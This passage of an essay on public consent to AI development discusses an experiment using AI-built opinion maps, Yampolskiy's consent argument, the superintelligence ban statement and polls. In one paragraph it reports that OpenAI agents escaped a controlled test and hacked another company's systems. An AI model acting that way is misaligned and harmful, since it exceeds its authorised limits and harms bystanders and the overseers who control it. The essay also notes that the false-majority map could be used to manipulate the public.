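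The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Some had already spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions, and some had not. In both cases, about half saw a map of other people's views. An AI had read those people's interviews and placed each person on the map according to how strongly it predicted they would support the policy. Participants who saw the map had to explore the profiles of three people with different views, which included recordings of their voices. Then everyone learned the result of the vote, which was simulated so that every participant lost.

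The map had a large effect on how people felt about losing. Among people who hadn't been interviewed, those who saw it trusted the decisions more by 0.71 standard deviations, which would put the average person who saw the map above about 76 percent of those who didn't. They also felt they understood the decisions better, by 0.77 standard deviations. The effect on their willingness to comply was about half as large (0.34 standard deviations) and less certain (p = 0.06). The losers seem to have become more accepting of the decisions even though the map didn't measurably change which policies people supported.

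Being interviewed made people feel more heard, but it weakened the map's effect on trust, from 0.71 to about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had told their stories felt more invested in the process and reacted worse when it went against them. A city that holds long public consultations about driverless cars after it has made up its mind could provoke the same reaction.

A more worrying problem is that the experiment showed participants a false majority. The interviews were genuine, but the researchers made the map match the simulated result by selecting profiles so that most of the people on it seemed to disagree with the participant. One participant wondered whether the vote percentages were real and was reassured by hearing their own voice among the recordings. A government could use the same technique to make people accept a decision that most of them had opposed, so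 feeling that a process is fair isn't good evidence that it is.

The stakes in the experiment were also lower than in a life-and-death decision, since the votes didn't change anyone's wages. A pedestrian who lost a vote on driverless taxis might accept the result at first but reject it after a taxi hit her, and the researchers couldn't have measured that change.

### Is developing powerful AI an experiment on everyone?

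Fulay and colleagues got approval from an ethics board and informed consent from every participant before showing them other people's opinions about wages. A company developing a much more powerful AI doesn't need the public's consent. Research ethics rules mainly protect the people researchers study, and developing a product normally doesn't count as studying anyone.

Developers can still expose people outside the company to their tests. Last summer, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company had known at first (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The other company was a bystander, just as a pedestrian is. Building such systems is clearly experimental by van de Poel's definition, because there is too little experience with them to assess the risks.

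Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody could validly consent to the building of an AI much more intelligent than people, even if its developers asked. Informed consent requires knowing what one is agreeing to, and he argues that nobody can predict what such an AI would do. He concludes that building it would be an experiment on people who have not consented, and therefore unethical. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, which he co-wrote, defends the claim about prediction by arguing that even today's systems are "black boxes" whose decisions nobody can explain or accurately and consistently predict.

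Consent can be valid even when nobody can predict the outcome. Healthy volunteers can consent to a first-in-human drug trial, although nobody knows what the drug will do to them. They need to understand what the researchers don't know, but Faden and Beauchamp require only substantial understanding.

But those volunteers differ from the public in other ways. Researchers start with a low dose in a few people, volunteers can leave the trial, and the worst outcome is mostly limited to people who agreed to take part. If a very powerful AI escaped its developers' control, it could kill people who had refused, and nobody could withdraw. So Yampolskiy's conclusion may be right for a different reason, which is that even someone who perfectly understood the risk could consent only for herself.

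Yampolskiy's own remedy would leave the decision to experts, without asking the public. *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?* (Yampolskiy, 2013) proposed review boards like those for medical research. AI experts would decide whether each proposal was for a limited system, such as a spellchecker, or might lead to AGI. Research that might lead to uncontrolled AGI could lose its funding or be banned, with a possible exception for safety work. American medical boards must include at least one member who isn't a scientist and one with no connection to the institution, but a board made up only of AI experts would leave out the people who bear the risk.

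### Strong public buy-in

On October 22, 2025, scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Under their one-sentence statement, organised by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, the ban would last until scientists widely agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until building it had "strong public buy-in".

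*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) summarises a poll that the institute released with the statement. Of the Americans surveyed, 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes too far, since the other 95 percent could include people who were unsure or wanted fairly light rules. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that AI developers had never asked humanity whether this was acceptable and that the institute had, but the poll covered only Americans, who make up about 4 percent of humanity.

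In a comment on Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a reader asked whether any technology, from fire and the printing press to cars and mobile phones, had ever met the statement's two criteria, and suspected that they were an excuse to hold back AI more or less forever. The challenge is fair, because if the inventors of the car had needed strong public buy-in before building one, we might still not have cars.

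Some technologies have faced a public vote, though. In 1978, Austrians narrowly voted against opening a completed nuclear power station, which never went into operation. In 1998, Swiss voters rejected, by about two to one, a proposal to ban genetically modified animals and the release of genetically modified organisms. Both votes came after scientists had developed the technology. The reader's examples also differ from superintelligence in what could go wrong. Early cars killed people one crash at a time, so governments could respond with speed limits and licences, but nobody would be left to write rules if superintelligence caused human extinction.

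The policy writer Dean Ball objected to the ban's "until proven safe" condition because he didn't see how existing AI research could continue under it. He also warned that a global organisation strong enough to enforce a ban on superintelligence could itself be dangerous. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, described it as only a demand for adequate safety measures. Zvi, another signatory, doubts that anyone could ever prove superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. That standard makes the public's role more important, because scientists who can estimate the risk still can't decide for everyone else how much of it is acceptable.

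The statement doesn't define "strong public buy-in". It could mean 51 percent of Americans in one poll, or two-thirds of voters in every country over several years. It also doesn't specify how the public should come to agree. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, recalls people there saying they needed to "sell the public on AGI" so that the public wouldn't stop them from building it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that AI companies present AGI as the next stage of human history and themselves as its necessary stewards, which makes their plans hard to challenge. People who agree because they think AGI will be built anyway are resigned to it, which is not the same as authorising it.

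### What the public says it wants

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 2026, 55 percent of Americans said slowing down AI development would be a good thing, and 13 percent said it would be a bad thing. The rest were unsure or didn't answer. By 73 to 23 percent, respondents considered it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, according to The Straits Times.

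In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Eighty-six percent wanted companies to be required to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated.

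These results are fairly consistent with other recent polls. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in October that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control.

On details, people's answers depend on the question. A September survey of 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. When Quinnipiac asked about stopping only powerful systems, and only until someone could evaluate them, 30 percent were in favor. Most people in the CBS survey also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Americans could have both a slowdown and a lead if China slowed down too, but survey respondents can't make that happen.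 If a legislator had to choose between a slowdown and a lead, these answers wouldn't show which one people would give up.

A poll measures what people prefer, but answering one doesn't give anyone permission to act. Telling a pollster that AI is developing at about the right speed, or that it should stop, doesn't authorise a company to continue or require it to stop. The 1,277 people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll couldn't consent for the rest of the country, because the pollster chose them to represent other people's opinions, not to make decisions for them. They also can't withdraw their answers if they change their minds later.

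A pollster also cannot assume that the answers are informed. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, but someone can follow the news without knowing what a company would have to stop doing or what medical research might take longer. The published results of these polls report no test of whether respondents understood these effects. In Tully and colleagues' studies, people who knew less about AI were often keener to use it, so a better-informed public might answer differently.

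However, a lack of information weakens consent more than it weakens refusal. A patient must understand an operation to authorise it, but if she refuses without understanding it, the surgeon still lacks her permission. Likewise, a company can't dismiss the public's opposition as ignorant and then proceed as if the public had agreed. At most, it can argue that elected officials should overrule the public, and that voters may later accept the decision.

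Americans also disagree about who should decide. In a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28 percent chose the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. Respondents to a Future of Life Institute (2025) poll ranked international scientific organisations first, followed by national regulators, independent scientific organisations and AI companies. The two surveys offered different options, and the institute campaigns for stricter rules. But only about a quarter of the voters in the Fox survey chose Congress, which, unlike the scientific organisations, can make decisions that bind the companies.
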